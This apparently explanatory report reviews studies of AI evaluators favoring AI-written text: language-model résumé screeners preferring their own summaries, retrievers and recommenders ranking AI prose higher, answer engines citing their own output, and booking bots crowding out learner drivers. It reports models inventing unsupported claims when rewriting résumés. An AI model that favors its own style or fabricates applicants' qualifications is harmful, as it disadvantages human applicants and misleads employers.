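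The manager's best plan is to spend Q(1 − Q)V on checking one candidate and nothing on the other. Suppose the manager checks both, but checks A more carefully. If A's result is good, A gets the job even if B's is good too, because the more careful check is more convincing. If A's result is bad, B gets the job even if B's is also bad, because a bad result from a less careful check means less. B's result can't change the decision, so any effort spent on checking B is wasted.

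An unbiased manager doesn't care which candidate to check, but the choice affects each candidate's chance of getting the job. The checked candidate is hired with probability ½ + (Q − ½)e, where Q is the share of candidates who are good and e is the manager's effort. If three-quarters of candidates are good and V is 4, effort is 0.75 and that probability is 69%. A manager with any preference for A, however small, will therefore check A, and B will get the job 31% of the time. If only a quarter of candidates are good, the manager checks B instead, probably finds a reason to reject B, and hires A by default, so A again gets the job 69% of the time.

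Higher stakes increase the favorite's advantage. If V were 2 instead of 4, the manager would put in half as much effort and the favorite would win 59% of the time. Davies and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why men's advantage grows with seniority. In the published version, *On the Magnification of Small Biases in Hiring* (Davies, Van Wesep and Waters, 2024), a board choosing a chief executive may pick its favorite most often even if it initially believes this candidate is the weaker one.

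There is some evidence that evaluators behave this way. Davies and colleagues cite field experiments by Bartos and others (2016) in which employers spent less time on résumés from people with minority-sounding names, while landlords spent more time on rental applications from people with such names. This is consistent with employers looking for reasons to accept applicants and landlords looking for reasons to reject them. Their model also makes a prediction that could distinguish it from evaluators simply setting a higher bar for some groups. If investors demand more of women, the women they turn down should do better on average than the men they turn down. If investors are instead skeptical of most ventures and investigate women's ventures more closely, the women they turn down should do worse, because each has failed a check the men never faced.

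Halving a small bias may barely narrow the gap, because even a tiny preference is enough to decide who gets the attention.

This probably applies to some AI evaluators more than others. An AI screener that reads every cover letter in full, for a fraction of a cent, has little reason to concentrate on one applicant. A shopping assistant that sees a hundred titles and opens three product pages is much more like the manager in the model. Even then, the AI style would have to be recognizable from the title, before the assistant chose which pages to open.

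### From gender to writing style

The arithmetic of how a small bias compounds across stages is the same whether evaluators mark people down for their gender or their writing, but the assumptions about how the bias persists are harder to apply to writing.

Losses can build up faster online than through promotions, which take decades. A marketplace can update its rankings many times a day, so a listing may go through more rounds in a month than a manager does in a career. But the bias has to last while the losses build up, and companies replace their models every few months. Martell's result requires a constant difference in ratings, and the difference won't be constant if each new model favors a somewhat different style. Żatuchin found shared preferences across five models, which suggests that the bias might survive some replacements, though all five were of roughly the same generation.

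Du and colleagues also let the bias respond to its own results, so that women faced more discrimination where men dominated the level above. A temporary quota then had a lasting effect only if norms outside the company had no influence at all. AI could create a similar loop, though this is still conjecture, if fewer people write without help, newer models train on less human prose, and those models then rate it lower.

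A person's gender is usually apparent at every stage of a career, while writing style shows only in writing. The potter's letter and written exercise may reveal that she works without AI, but her interview won't, and neither will a bowl that a customer has already bought. Ten biased stages are therefore unlikely for most jobs. Two independent stages, each with a ratio of 0.84, would give her a combined ratio of 0.71, and a fair interview might then narrow the gap slightly.

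Differences in spread could matter even more than differences in the average. Meldgin and colleagues found that they often did in the case of gender, and Robison-Cox and colleagues got a similar gap between men and women whether they gave men a bonus or made men's scores more variable. With AI, this could favor unassisted people. If AI help makes applications more alike, unassisted applicants will be overrepresented among both the worst and the best. Suppose their scores average 0.2 lower but have a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1. At a cut-off that half of assisted applicants pass, unassisted applicants pass at 0.87 times the assisted rate. That rises to 1.08 times at a cut-off that 10% of assisted applicants pass, and 1.76 times at one that 1% pass, so the disadvantage reverses where scarcity was supposed to make it worst. This reversal requires an evaluator that recognizes exceptional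 human writing, and a model that prefers AI style may not.

The largest difference from the simulations is that people can change their writing style. A woman in the simulations remains a woman in every round, however often she has lost out, but the potter can have a chatbot rewrite her next listing. If the bias costs her $50 a month in profit and a good model costs $20, she can stop the losses from growing by paying this gate tax. For people who can pay it early, the tax roughly limits how much they can lose to the bias.

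The disadvantage can grow larger for some people than for others. The potter has to realize that her writing style is the problem, which she can't tell from slow sales alone. If she takes three years to work it out, changing her prose won't make up for the missing sales history, which the marketplace uses to rank her, or for the kiln she couldn't afford. Nothing limits the disadvantage for people who can't get good assistance or refuse on principle to use it, and the comparison with gender is much closer for them.

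## What happens to job applicants who write without AI?

Researchers have tested AI evaluators on real people's writing and have also followed applicants into jobs. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reports a laboratory test on 2,245 résumés from LiveCareer, a résumé-building site. Job seekers in 24 occupations wrote them before AI writing tools were common, so the text was almost certainly human.

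Xu and colleagues changed only the executive summary, the short paragraph in which applicants describe themselves. They gave a language model the rest of the résumé and had it write a new summary of 30 to 80 words (the median human-written summary had 50). They then gave the same model both summaries in random order and asked it to pick the stronger candidate, without the rest of the résumé or a job description. They tested nine models, from GPT-4o down to a version of Llama with one billion parameters.

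### How strong is the preference?

Xu and colleagues define bias as the probability that the model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the human one. One of the two always wins, so if the model picks its own with probability s:

bias = s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1

GPT-4o's bias of 82% therefore means a choice share of about 91%. Six of the nine models had a bias between 67% and 82%, or choice shares of about 83% to 91%. Pagan and colleagues quote the bias range as if it were the range of choice shares, which makes the preference look weaker than it was.

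These figures are already adjusted for quality. The adjustment uses a regression to estimate how often a model would pick its own summary if the two summaries in each pair were alike in length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. Without the adjustment, eight of the nine models favored their own summaries, with biases of 26% to 98%. At 98%, the human summary won only about 22 of the 2,245 comparisons. With so few human wins, the adjusted figure for that model depends heavily on the regression's assumptions.

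As a second check, 18 online workers judged 30 pairs of summaries each. Half of the workers compared human summaries with AI ones, and the other half compared two AI summaries. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently picked their own summaries even where the workers thought the human one was better. But only three people judged each model's pairs, and they could open the full résumé, which the models could not.

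### Style or missing facts?

That difference matters because the AI summaries often contained more information. One applicant wrote a few lines about being friendly, analytical and good at solving network problems. GPT-4o's replacement mentioned a degree from Ohio State, fluency in English and Twi, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. Someone who saw only the summaries would have good reason to prefer GPT-4o's. An employer's screening model would normally receive the whole résumé, though, and could find those facts further down.

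Xu and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which the models only polished the human summary and were told not to add or remove anything. The table shows the adjusted choice shares derived from their regression results.

| Evaluator | AI summary written from scratch | Human summary polished by AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89% | 73% |
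| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 77% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 83% | 82% |

GPT-4o and Qwen lost much of their preference, so added facts probably explain some of it. The other four models' preferences changed less. Even polishing sometimes changed more than style, because the models did not always follow the instruction. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B added the description "results-driven" and a promise to clients of a "positive and productive experience," neither of which the applicant had written.

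The three smallest models had weaker preferences or none. When the models wrote summaries from scratch, Mistral 7B chose its own 64% of the time, and the two small Llama models chose theirs 56% and 49% of the time.

### Does it matter which model the employer uses?

Xu and colleagues call the effect self-preference, but each model compared human summaries only with its own. These comparisons therefore can't distinguish a preference for the model's own prose from a preference for AI prose in general.

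Xu and colleagues' comparisons between models are more informative. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own (a bias of −39% before the quality adjustment and about −18% after it). Llama 3.3 70B showed almost no preference. Only DeepSeek-V3 clearly favored its own summaries, by 12% over GPT-4o's and 15.5% over Llama's after the adjustment. When the researchers instead measured quality by the online workers' judgments, none of the models showed a statistically significant self-preference.

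This fits Żatuchin's finding, from the data of Laurito and colleagues, that models share preferences, so the potter would probably fare no better with an employer that uses a different screening model.

### From a preference to a shortlist

Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting 30 times for each of the 24 occupations to estimate the effect on who gets an interview. In each run, they drew five résumés and entered each one twice, once with the human summary and once with a summary by the evaluator's own model. The evaluator then picked four finalists from the ten summaries. An unbiased evaluator would pick two of each kind on average.

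On average across three evaluators, assisted applicants were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and narrowest in fields such as agriculture. Read literally, which is the more cautious interpretation, these figures mean that unassisted applicants passed at 0.63 to 0.81 times the rate of assisted applicants. But Xu and colleagues elsewhere use "more likely" for a difference between two probabilities. If they do so here, 60% could mean that assisted applicants took 80% of the places and unassisted applicants 20%, for a ratio of 0.25.

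In the simulation, half of the applicants use the evaluator's own model and the other half use no AI. At a ratio of 0.63, an unassisted applicant has a 31% chance of getting one of the four places, compared with 40% without bias. If the ratio stayed the same but nine of the ten applicants used AI, the chance would fall to 26%.

Two other assumptions probably exaggerate the effect. The first is that every assisted applicant competes with an unassisted one who has had exactly the same career, while real applicants differ in ways that matter more than style. The second is that the evaluator sees only the summaries.

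Pagan and colleagues had evaluators score AI-written cover letters on a ten-point scale. The strongest average preference for any one writing model fell from 0.45 points to 0.12 when the evaluators could also read the CV. In the worst case, strong candidates had letters from a small free model and weaker candidates had letters from DeepSeek V3.2. This difference in models pushed about 1.8 of the 25 strong candidates out of the top half, and random variation in the scores displaced about two more.

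Pagan and colleagues argue that people who use no AI would lose more than this, but they did not test it. The results of Xu and colleagues make the claim plausible. The effect of an unassisted letter submitted with a full CV could fall anywhere between the two studies' results, or below both if evaluators treat a well-written human letter like a good AI one.

### Can employers correct the bias?

Xu and colleagues tried two simple fixes. One was to instruct the evaluator to judge only the résumé's content and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI wrote it. This cut Llama 3.3 70B's bias from 79% to 30%, but GPT-4o's only from 82% to 61% and DeepSeek-V3's only from 72% to 60%.

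The other fix was a majority vote between the evaluator and the two small Llama models, which had little or no bias. This reduced the bias of all three evaluators to between 23% and 30%. Xu and colleagues report that the two fixes reduced bias by 17% to 63% overall, but their results for Llama's vote show a 71% reduction. An evaluator with a remaining bias of 30% still picks the AI summary 65% of the time.

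The vote may also make the evaluator worse at telling strong candidates from weak ones. If two coin tosses replaced the small models, the coins would disagree half the time and leave the decision to the evaluator. The other half, they would agree and outvote it at random, so any bias would fall by exactly half. GPT-4o's would drop from 82% to 41% without any résumé being judged more fairly. The small models did better than that, but the smallest one chose nearly at random, since the measured features of the summaries explained almost none of its choices. The experiment can't show whether adding such voters made it harder to identify the stronger candidate, because both summaries in every pair described the same person.

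Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) propose a different fix, a "two-ticket" scheme in which the employer's algorithm rewrites every résumé and considers the new version together with the original. The potter would then get an AI-written version without paying a gate tax. The researchers prove that the scheme has certain benefits in a mathematical model of hiring, but in practice the rewritten version might contain things she never said. In the tests for *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026), a fully automated pipeline made up some names or contact details for résumés that lacked them.

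### When applicants tailor their résumés with AI

Invented content is also common when applicants do the rewriting. In *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, Pappalardo (2026) had three freely downloadable models rewrite real résumés to match real job postings, all from before ChatGPT. The simulation covered eight occupations, four ways of prompting and ten successive rewrites. Pappalardo used a score for the similarity between résumé and posting to represent the employer's screening software.

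After one rewrite, more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20 had lost their places. Picking five names at random would replace 75% of them on average, so one rewrite caused at least two-thirds as much turnover as random selection would. The original ranking may not have been good, since similarity to a job posting is a crude measure of merit. But language models used as evaluators also seem to favor it. Pagan and colleagues found that, without the CV, their evaluators weighted a cover letter's similarity to the job advertisement almost three times as heavily as readability, the next strongest feature.

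Between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences contained something the original résumé did not support. Some of it may have been true, since people leave things out of résumés. When Pappalardo removed or replaced this content, nearly all of the apparent improvement in match disappeared, and so did most of the added similarity between competing résumés. But more than a third of the original top five still lost their places, so an employer who checked every claim would not recover the original ranking.

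Everyone in the simulation rewrites their résumé with AI, so the simulation does not directly measure what happens to an applicant who refuses. Her score would stay the same while her rivals' scores rose, mostly because of claims that their original résumés did not support. This problem is different from AI-favoring bias, because an unbiased evaluator that believed every claim would still rank her lower.

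### How human employers respond

Writing help can also improve people's chances with human employers. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023; the 2025 journal version lists the first author as Wiles) describes a field experiment with 480,948 people who joined an online labor market in the summer of 2021. The site randomly gave half of them software that flagged errors in their profiles and suggested improvements in wording and style, but did not write the text for them.

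About 3.1% of the people without the software found work in their first month, compared with about 3.3% of those with it, a relative increase of 8% (95% confidence interval: 3% to 13%). The two groups sent the same number of applications and asked for similar wages, so the writing itself probably made the difference. The ratio of the pass rate without the software to the pass rate with it was 0.93. This is much closer to 1 than in the simulation by Xu and colleagues, but spelling and style suggestions are a far weaker form of help than a rewritten summary.

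Van Inwegen and colleagues asked whether good writing helps applicants because it reveals ability or because it makes their qualifications easier to see. If it reveals ability, software that improves everyone's writing should lead employers to hire worse workers and be disappointed by them. Instead, employers were just as satisfied with the workers who had used the software, privately rating them 8.84 out of ten on average, compared with 8.835 for the others. So at least some of the assisted applicants' advantage is a real improvement that benefits both them and employers. The software improved spelling mainly among the weaker half of spellers, which suggests that someone who already writes well, like the potter, would have gained little from it.

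Software that writes the whole application could have a different effect. In April 2023, the job site Freelancer introduced a tool that drafts a cover letter for each job. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) analyzes five million letters from the site and finds that the tool made letters much better tailored to the job, with suggestive evidence that it helped workers get callbacks. But when anyone can produce a tailored letter in seconds, employers can no longer use it to tell who read the advertisement carefully. Galdin and Silbert, cited by Pagan and colleagues, studied the same site and found that widespread AI use caused high-ability workers to be hired 19% less often. A skilled writer without AI can therefore lose out even when a human employer has no preference for AI text, because her good letter no longer sets her apart.

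Some recruiters react against AI, which could help unassisted applicants. Cawley (2026), in *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people*, reports that 90% of recruiters in one study admitted rejecting real candidates they had mistaken for AI. This is weak evidence of a penalty for AI-sounding prose, since a recruiter might suspect a candidate is fake for many other reasons. Recruiters could also make this mistake about someone who wrote every word herself. Haverals and Martin's labeled passages provide better evidence that people mark down AI writing.

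Applicants seem to be responding to both pressures. *Job applicants know AI is reading their CV* (Cawley, 2026) reports that some are revising their CVs to get past AI screening, while *Neither side thinks hiring is working* (Cawley, 2026) reports that young job seekers are rewriting theirs for fear of sounding like AI. The two pressures could partly cancel out if a human recruiter reads the applications that pass an AI screen. But the recruiter would have to pass unassisted applicants 23% more often than assisted ones to offset even the smallest gap in the simulation by Xu and colleagues.

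### How often does the model decide?

The harm to unassisted applicants depends on whether a model only helps recruiters or rejects people by itself, and there is little good data on this. In a 2024 ResumeBuilder survey that Xu and colleagues cite, seven in ten companies expected to use AI in hiring in 2025. Neither that figure nor SHRM's broader figure for HR shows how many companies let a model reject applicants without human review, and the Irish Times report on AI filters doesn't give a count either.

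Some employers use AI extensively but leave hiring decisions to people. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, describes a field experiment in which a firm received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned eligible applicants to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated the interviews and made every hiring decision. Applicants assigned to the AI interviewer received more job offers than those assigned to a human, and more of them started work and stayed through the first months.

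A final human decision does much less to help applicants whom a model has already filtered out. As Pagan and colleagues point out, a recruiter will probably notice at the interview if a weaker candidate got through because of a good letter. But a strong candidate whom the model ranked too low never reaches the interview, and neither she nor the employer is likely to find out why.

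## Do search and recommendation systems rank AI-written text higher?

A search engine has to show people the potter's post on celadon before they can judge it. Many search systems now use a neural retriever, a small language model that matches texts by meaning instead of by shared words, and online shops can use similar models to recommend products. Such a system has source bias if it tends to rank AI-written text above human text with the same content. In experiments, retrievers trained in the usual way show this bias, though it is moderate on average, and some other retrievers tend to rank the human text higher.

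### How does a neural retriever rank pages?

The retriever turns every page into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the page's content, and stores the results. When someone searches, it turns the query into a vector of the same length, multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products:

score = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

Here q is the query's vector, d is the page's vector, and n is often 768. The pages with the highest scores come first.

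Developers usually train a retriever on questions paired with passages that people have marked as relevant. Training raises the relevant passage's score and lowers the scores of other passages. The most common training set is MS MARCO, a large collection of questions and human-written passages.

The numbers in a vector can reflect writing style as well as meaning. Suppose a vector had only three numbers, two for the topic and one for how smooth the prose is. A query about celadon might be (2, 1, 0.5), and the potter's post might be (1, 1, 0), which scores 3. An AI rewrite with the same content but smoother prose might be (1, 1, 1), which scores 3.5 and ranks higher, although the searcher never asked for smooth prose.

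### How large is the bias?

Dai and colleagues first reported source bias in 2024, in *Neural retrievers are biased towards LLM-generated content*. They had the model Llama 2 rewrite human passages, put both versions into one collection and checked which the retrievers ranked higher. They then built Cocktail, now the common test for source bias, by adding an AI rewrite of each passage to standard search datasets.

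A separate team reproduced the original result with four retrievers (Xion and Nejdl, 2026, *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*). On SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, the retriever ANCE ranked the correct human passage first for 15% of queries and its AI version first for 25%. The gap was much smaller across the top five results, probably because the human version often ranked just below the AI version.

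The broadest test is by Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, who ran 13 retrievers on 14 Cocktail datasets. They looked at the first five results and weighted each place by 1/log₂(1 + i), where i is the rank. First place therefore counts 1, second place 0.63 and fifth place 0.39. The measure is:

source preference = human share of the total weight − AI share of the total weight

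The measure runs from −1, when all five results are AI-written, to +1, when all five are human-written. If AI texts take first, third and fifth place, they have 64% of the weight and the measure is −0.28.

| Type of retriever | Tests that favored AI text | Range of source preference |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained on relevance labels, as in MS MARCO | 70 of 70 | −0.340 to −0.010 |
| Five general-purpose models | 29 of 70 | −0.236 to +0.642 |
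| Three trained without relevance labels | 16 of 42 | −0.348 to +0.428 |

In the first group, 61 of the 70 results were statistically significant. The average was about −0.10, which means that AI text had 55% of the weight and human text 45%, so human text got about 0.81 times as much prominence. The AI passages were often shorter, but length doesn't explain the gap, because these retrievers still ranked them higher after Huang and colleagues made them longer than the human ones.

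A retriever can work well without the bias. BGE, one of the five general-purpose models, was about as accurate across the 14 datasets as DRAGON, the most accurate model in the first group, but its average source preference was only −0.01, compared with −0.10 for DRAGON. Another general-purpose model, GTE, favored AI text on 13 of the 14 datasets, so a company would have to test its own retriever to know which kind of text it favors.

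### Is it because AI text is predictable?

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure about each word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. AI text usually has low perplexity because language models write by picking likely words. *Perplexity-Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that retrievers overrate such text because they start out as language models, and because learning to predict words and learning to retrieve passages change a model in partly the same way.

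In the first experiment, Llama 2 rewrote the same documents at several temperature settings, which control how random a model's word choices are. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, and ANCE gave that text higher scores. The correlation between perplexity and score was stronger than −0.8 on each of three datasets. But the correlations were calculated from averages over all the documents at each temperature. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual documents, so the correlations don't show how much perplexity matters for any one page.

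Wang and colleagues then estimated the causal effect of perplexity for six retrievers on three datasets. Ten of the 18 estimates were negative and statistically significant, and two were positive but not significant. The method compares AI and human versions and attributes the whole difference in their scores to perplexity. In essence, it calculates:

effect of perplexity = (average AI score − average human score) / (average AI perplexity − average human perplexity)

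The denominator of this fraction is negative because AI text is more predictable, so the result is negative whenever AI text scores higher, whatever the reason. The estimate is valid only if AI authorship affects scores solely through perplexity, but Huang and colleagues found that AI passages also tend to use more specific words.

In more direct tests, perplexity had a small effect at most. Xion and Nejdl took pairs of human and AI passages and checked how often the passage that was more predictable to the retriever also got the higher score. For the retriever Contriever on SciFact, this happened in 42% of pairs before training on MS MARCO and 46% afterward, while chance would give 50%. (They measured predictability by attaching the output layer of an ordinary language model to the retriever, and that layer may fit poorly after the retriever is retrained.) Huang and colleagues found correlations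 of only −0.02 to −0.03 between perplexity and score across about 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages, so perplexity accounted for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. It could still matter more when a system ranks two versions of the same passage, since both cover the same topic.

### Does the bias come from training?

Both 2026 papers trace source bias to retrievers' training data. Xion and Nejdl took retrievers trained without relevance labels and trained them further on different collections. The table shows the results for Contriever. Each figure is the first-place score for human text minus the first-place score for AI text, as a percentage of their average, so a negative figure means Contriever favored AI text.

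| Further training | Tested on SciFact | Tested on NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| None | +19.9% | +17.7% |
| MS MARCO | −25.5% | −22.6% |
| Human text from the tested dataset | −16.5% | +96.4% |
| AI rewrites of the tested dataset | −57.1% | −49.7% |

Training the retriever Contriever on MS MARCO switched its preference from human text to AI text, even though people wrote the dataset's passages. Training on NQ320K, a dataset of questions and human-written passages, made all four tested retrievers favor human text. Training on SciFact had mixed effects.

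One exception was a version of the retriever AugTriever that slightly favored human text on NQ320K after training on MS MARCO. This result is hard to interpret because the training had badly damaged both versions of AugTriever. They ranked a correct passage first for less than 10% of SciFact queries, down from more than 45% before the training.

Huang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with three retrievers on all 14 datasets. The retrievers favored AI text in 16 of 42 tests before training on MS MARCO and in 38 afterward. But where a retriever already had a strong preference for AI text, training often weakened it. On a medical dataset, for example, one retriever's score went from −0.348 to −0.189. Training on MS MARCO seems to move retrievers toward a moderate preference for AI text, whatever their preference was before.

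Huang and colleagues also propose a mechanism. In MS MARCO, the passages that people marked as relevant are more predictable than the rest and use slightly more specific words. AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. Under this kind of training, the ideal score is the logarithm of how much more common a passage is among relevant passages than among the others, plus a constant for each query. If predictable prose were twice as common among relevant passages as among others with similar content, every predictable passage would get a bonus of log 2, or about 0.69. AI text would get this bonus on almost any topic.

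The researchers tested this by changing which passages the retriever learned to reject. Developers normally include passages that look relevant but have no relevance label, and retrievers trained this way had an average source preference of −0.097. When the researchers used only passages that people had marked as relevant to other questions, style no longer separated the rejected passages from the accepted ones, and the average shrank to −0.023. The retriever also became less accurate.

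Huang and colleagues tested another fix, which doesn't require retraining. They calculated the average difference between the vectors of AI and human versions of 1,100 passages, then removed the component in that direction from every page's vector. In the celadon example, this would set the third number to zero, so both posts would score 3. On five datasets, the fix left about 10% of the original bias in ANCE and 48% to 67% in four other retrievers.

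This explanation doesn't settle why NQ320K shows the opposite effect. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since the retrievers were trained on human passages from the same collection that Xion and Nejdl used for the test. Contriever switched to favoring AI text after it was trained on the AI version of NQ320K, which fits that idea. Huang and colleagues call relevance training a plausible contributor to source bias, but don't claim it is the only cause.

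### Can clicks make the bias grow?

A higher rank brings more clicks, and companies often use clicks to train the next version of a ranking system. If AI text starts with a small ranking advantage, the next version could learn from the extra clicks that users prefer it. Writers would then have a reason to publish more AI text, and later systems would learn from collections that contain more of it.

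*Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias in User, Data, and Recommender System Feedback Loop* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2024) simulated this loop with product recommendations. It used Amazon data on health, beauty and sports products, along with ChatGPT rewrites of their descriptions. The recommendation systems predicted which product customers would review next from the descriptions of products they had already reviewed. Human annotators compared 50 pairs of descriptions in each category and showed no clear preference for either version. But even systems trained only on human text ranked the AI version higher in 21 of 24 tests. One of the largest gaps was on sports products, where the ranking score was 35 for human descriptions and 53 for AI ones.

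When Zhou and colleagues replaced more of the product descriptions in a customer's purchase history with AI-written versions, the systems favored AI descriptions more strongly, even without retraining. When they also retrained the systems on simulated clicks, the bias grew from round to round before leveling off. For beauty products, even systems that had initially favored human text came to favor AI text. The recommendations also became less accurate as AI text replaced human text.

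In the main simulation by Zhou and colleagues, customers see only the first item. The chance that a customer looks at the item in place k is k^−η, so fewer customers look beyond the top when η is larger, and the simulation sets η to infinity. Three other models of clicking gave similar results, which makes it less likely that this setting alone produced the growth.

A lead in clicks doesn't have to grow with retraining, though. Suppose an AI post ranks above the potter's in 60% of searches, and readers click the first result twice as often as the second. The AI post then gets 53% of the clicks (0.6 × ⅔ + 0.4 × ⅓). If a system retrained on those clicks put the AI post first in 53% of searches, it would be less biased than the old one. The bias grows only if the retrained system puts the AI post first in more than 60% of searches. This can easily happen, because a page that always scores slightly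 higher comes first every time.

When Zhou and colleagues applied earlier methods for correcting source bias, the feedback loop reversed, and the systems came to favor human text, which eventually dominated. They got a more stable balance between the two by training the system to give a description and its AI rewrite the same score.

### What do AI answer engines prefer?

An answer engine, such as ChatGPT with web search or Google's AI Overviews, retrieves several pages and then uses a language model to write an answer that cites some of them. The potter's post could therefore rank well and still go uncited.

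Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, built three generative search engines from small models by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. For each question, they compared the page that featured most in the answer with the one that featured least, and had a language model explain the difference. They combined tens of thousands of these comparisons into a list of rules for each engine, such as covering a topic comprehensively. Any two engines shared 79% to 84% of the rules on their combined list, so a page that does badly in one engine will probably do badly in the others.

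Preferences varied much more by subject. For the Google-based engine, the rules for shopping questions overlapped by only 35% to 40% with those for more general questions. Shopping answers favored practical instructions, while answers to research questions favored explanations of causes. So the potter would need to write differently for her shop than for her blog.

Wu and colleagues then had a language model rewrite pages to follow the rules. Each question came with five pages, so the average page accounts for about 20% of an answer. On shopping questions, rewriting a page raised its share from 18% to 34% in the Google-based engine, but only from 21% to 23% in the Anthropic-based one. Making the prose more fluent, without other changes, raised the share to 23% in the Google-based engine. These gains are for one page while the other four stay the same. If all five sellers rewrote their pages,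 the average share would still be 20%, and each seller would have done the extra work just to keep up. The answers mostly stayed as good or got slightly better, so readers would lose little.

The experiment doesn't show that engines favor text for being AI-written, because the rewrites also changed how pages were organized and how fully they covered the topic. A skilled human writer following the same rules might have done as well. *AI Search Collapse*, a study by the search-marketing firm Graphite, comes closer to separating authorship from quality. It gave GPT-5.2 a mix of web pages for each question and recorded which ones the model cited. A detector classified the existing pages as human-written or AI-written.

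| Type of page | Share cited |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 7.4% |
| AI-written | 9.4% |
| Written by GPT-5.2 from its own earlier answer | 38.9% |

The small advantage of ordinary AI pages disappeared when Graphite controlled for eight quality ratings, such as relevance and organization. But GPT-5.2 produced those ratings, so they could reflect a bias toward AI style. Controlling for them could then have removed the effect of that bias along with the effect of real differences in quality.

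The model's own pages kept an advantage of 26 percentage points after the same adjustment. This is much larger than the self-preference Żatuchin found for product texts, but the model's pages also repeated its earlier answer to the same question. Graphite couldn't tell whether the model favored its own style or its own conclusions. The result for the potter would be similar either way, because a rival who asked the model about celadon and published its answer would be far more likely to be cited.

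Graphite also simulated what happens when such pages build up online. In 80% of 1,528 simulations with three companies' models, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. One video game was in every initial answer about the best games but eventually disappeared. A small shop could drop out of recommendations in the same way, however well its pages were written. But the simulations added no new human-written pages, which might slow or stop the process.

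### What is known about live search engines?

The retriever experiments use research models on fixed collections, while commercial search engines also use other signals, such as links from other sites. A well-established blog might lose little from source bias because those signals could outweigh it, but a new blog would have less protection.

The evidence on live systems mostly concerns which pages they cite. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2025) conclude that answer engines such as Google's AI Overviews tend to cite content that is more predictable to the underlying model. This gives some support to the perplexity explanation for citation, although that explanation does poorly for retrievers. Ma and colleagues also find that polishing pages with a language model can make the engines' summaries more diverse and useful.

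Graphite collected the pages that ChatGPT cited in answers to about a thousand questions. An AI-text detector classed 39% of them as at least partly AI-written in January 2026 and 43% in June. The increase may not reflect bias, since Graphite also reports that AI now produces about as many new online articles as people do. If ChatGPT drew only on new articles and had no preference, about half of its citations would go to AI text. But it also cites older pages, most of which people wrote, so the share expected without bias is unknown. A direct test would be to publish human and AI versions of the same pages on comparable websites and track which versions the engine shows.

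## What happens when people compete with AI agents for sales, bookings and shared resources?

People can lose nearly everything to software even where nobody prefers machines. Suppose the potter wants an hour in a shared kiln. The studio's website releases canceled slots at random times and gives each one to whoever books it first. A rival has a bot, a program that visits the site automatically, and it checks every minute. The potter checks every hour. The bot finds a new slot after half a minute on average, and she gets it only if one of her checks falls within that gap, so her chance is:

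½ minute / 60 minutes = 1/120

That assumes she checks through the night. If she checks hourly for 16 hours a day, her chance is one in 180. If nine rivals have bots, the first one to check finds the slot about six seconds after it opens, so she wins one time in 600 even if she checks every hour, day and night. By comparison, when models chose between product listings written by humans and by GPT-4, they picked the human-written ones 11% of the time.

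The potter's chances at later slots depend on what the bot does after it wins. If its owner needs only one firing, the bot stops, and she has a better chance at the next slot. A reseller's bot keeps taking every slot it can get. With a one-in-120 chance at each slot, the potter would still have a 57% chance of winning at least one of the next 100, but it could take months for that many people to cancel.

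### Driving tests in Britain

Learner drivers in Britain also compete with bots for driving test slots, which they book through a website run by the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA). *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, examines the problem. Some bots look for cancellations on behalf of learners. Others work for resellers, who book slots using one learner's license number and later transfer them to a buyer. These bots don't require a language model, but AI agents could make them easier for ordinary people to set up.

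Web requests through the bot protection on DVSA's driving test booking site rose from about 10 million a day in September 2024 to 50 million a day one year later. Britain holds about two million driving tests a year, so the later rate amounts to roughly 9,000 requests per test. When DVSA introduced one key defense, bot developers got around it within a day. A weekday test costs £62, but some learners paid resellers up to £500. In a public call for evidence, 31% of the 21,656 people who answered the question said they had used a reseller, though people with a grievance were probably more likely to respond.

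Driving tests were in short supply before the bots arrived. The pandemic prevented an estimated 1.1 million tests, demand then grew, and in September 2025 DVSA had only 83 more full-time-equivalent examiners than in early 2021. Bots can't take driving tests, so they mainly changed who got a test and at what price. Learners also made things worse for one another by booking any free slot in the country and hoping to move it later. In September 2025, the average learner with a test booked in Inverness lived 133 kilometers away.

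DVSA limited swaps in 2025 and closed 880 business accounts between January and September. It then changed the booking rules in stages, which DVSA's *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services* (2026) sets out:

- Since March 31, 2026, learners can change a booking only twice, down from six times.
- Since May 12, only learners can book their tests. It is illegal for anyone else to do it for them, including their instructors.
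- Since June 9, learners can move a test only to one of the three nearest centers.

The terms of use now also prohibit bots and automated searches. According to DVSA's *New driving test booking rules*, the agency has suspended online booking for 1,178 license numbers after detecting unusual activity, but those learners can still book by phone.

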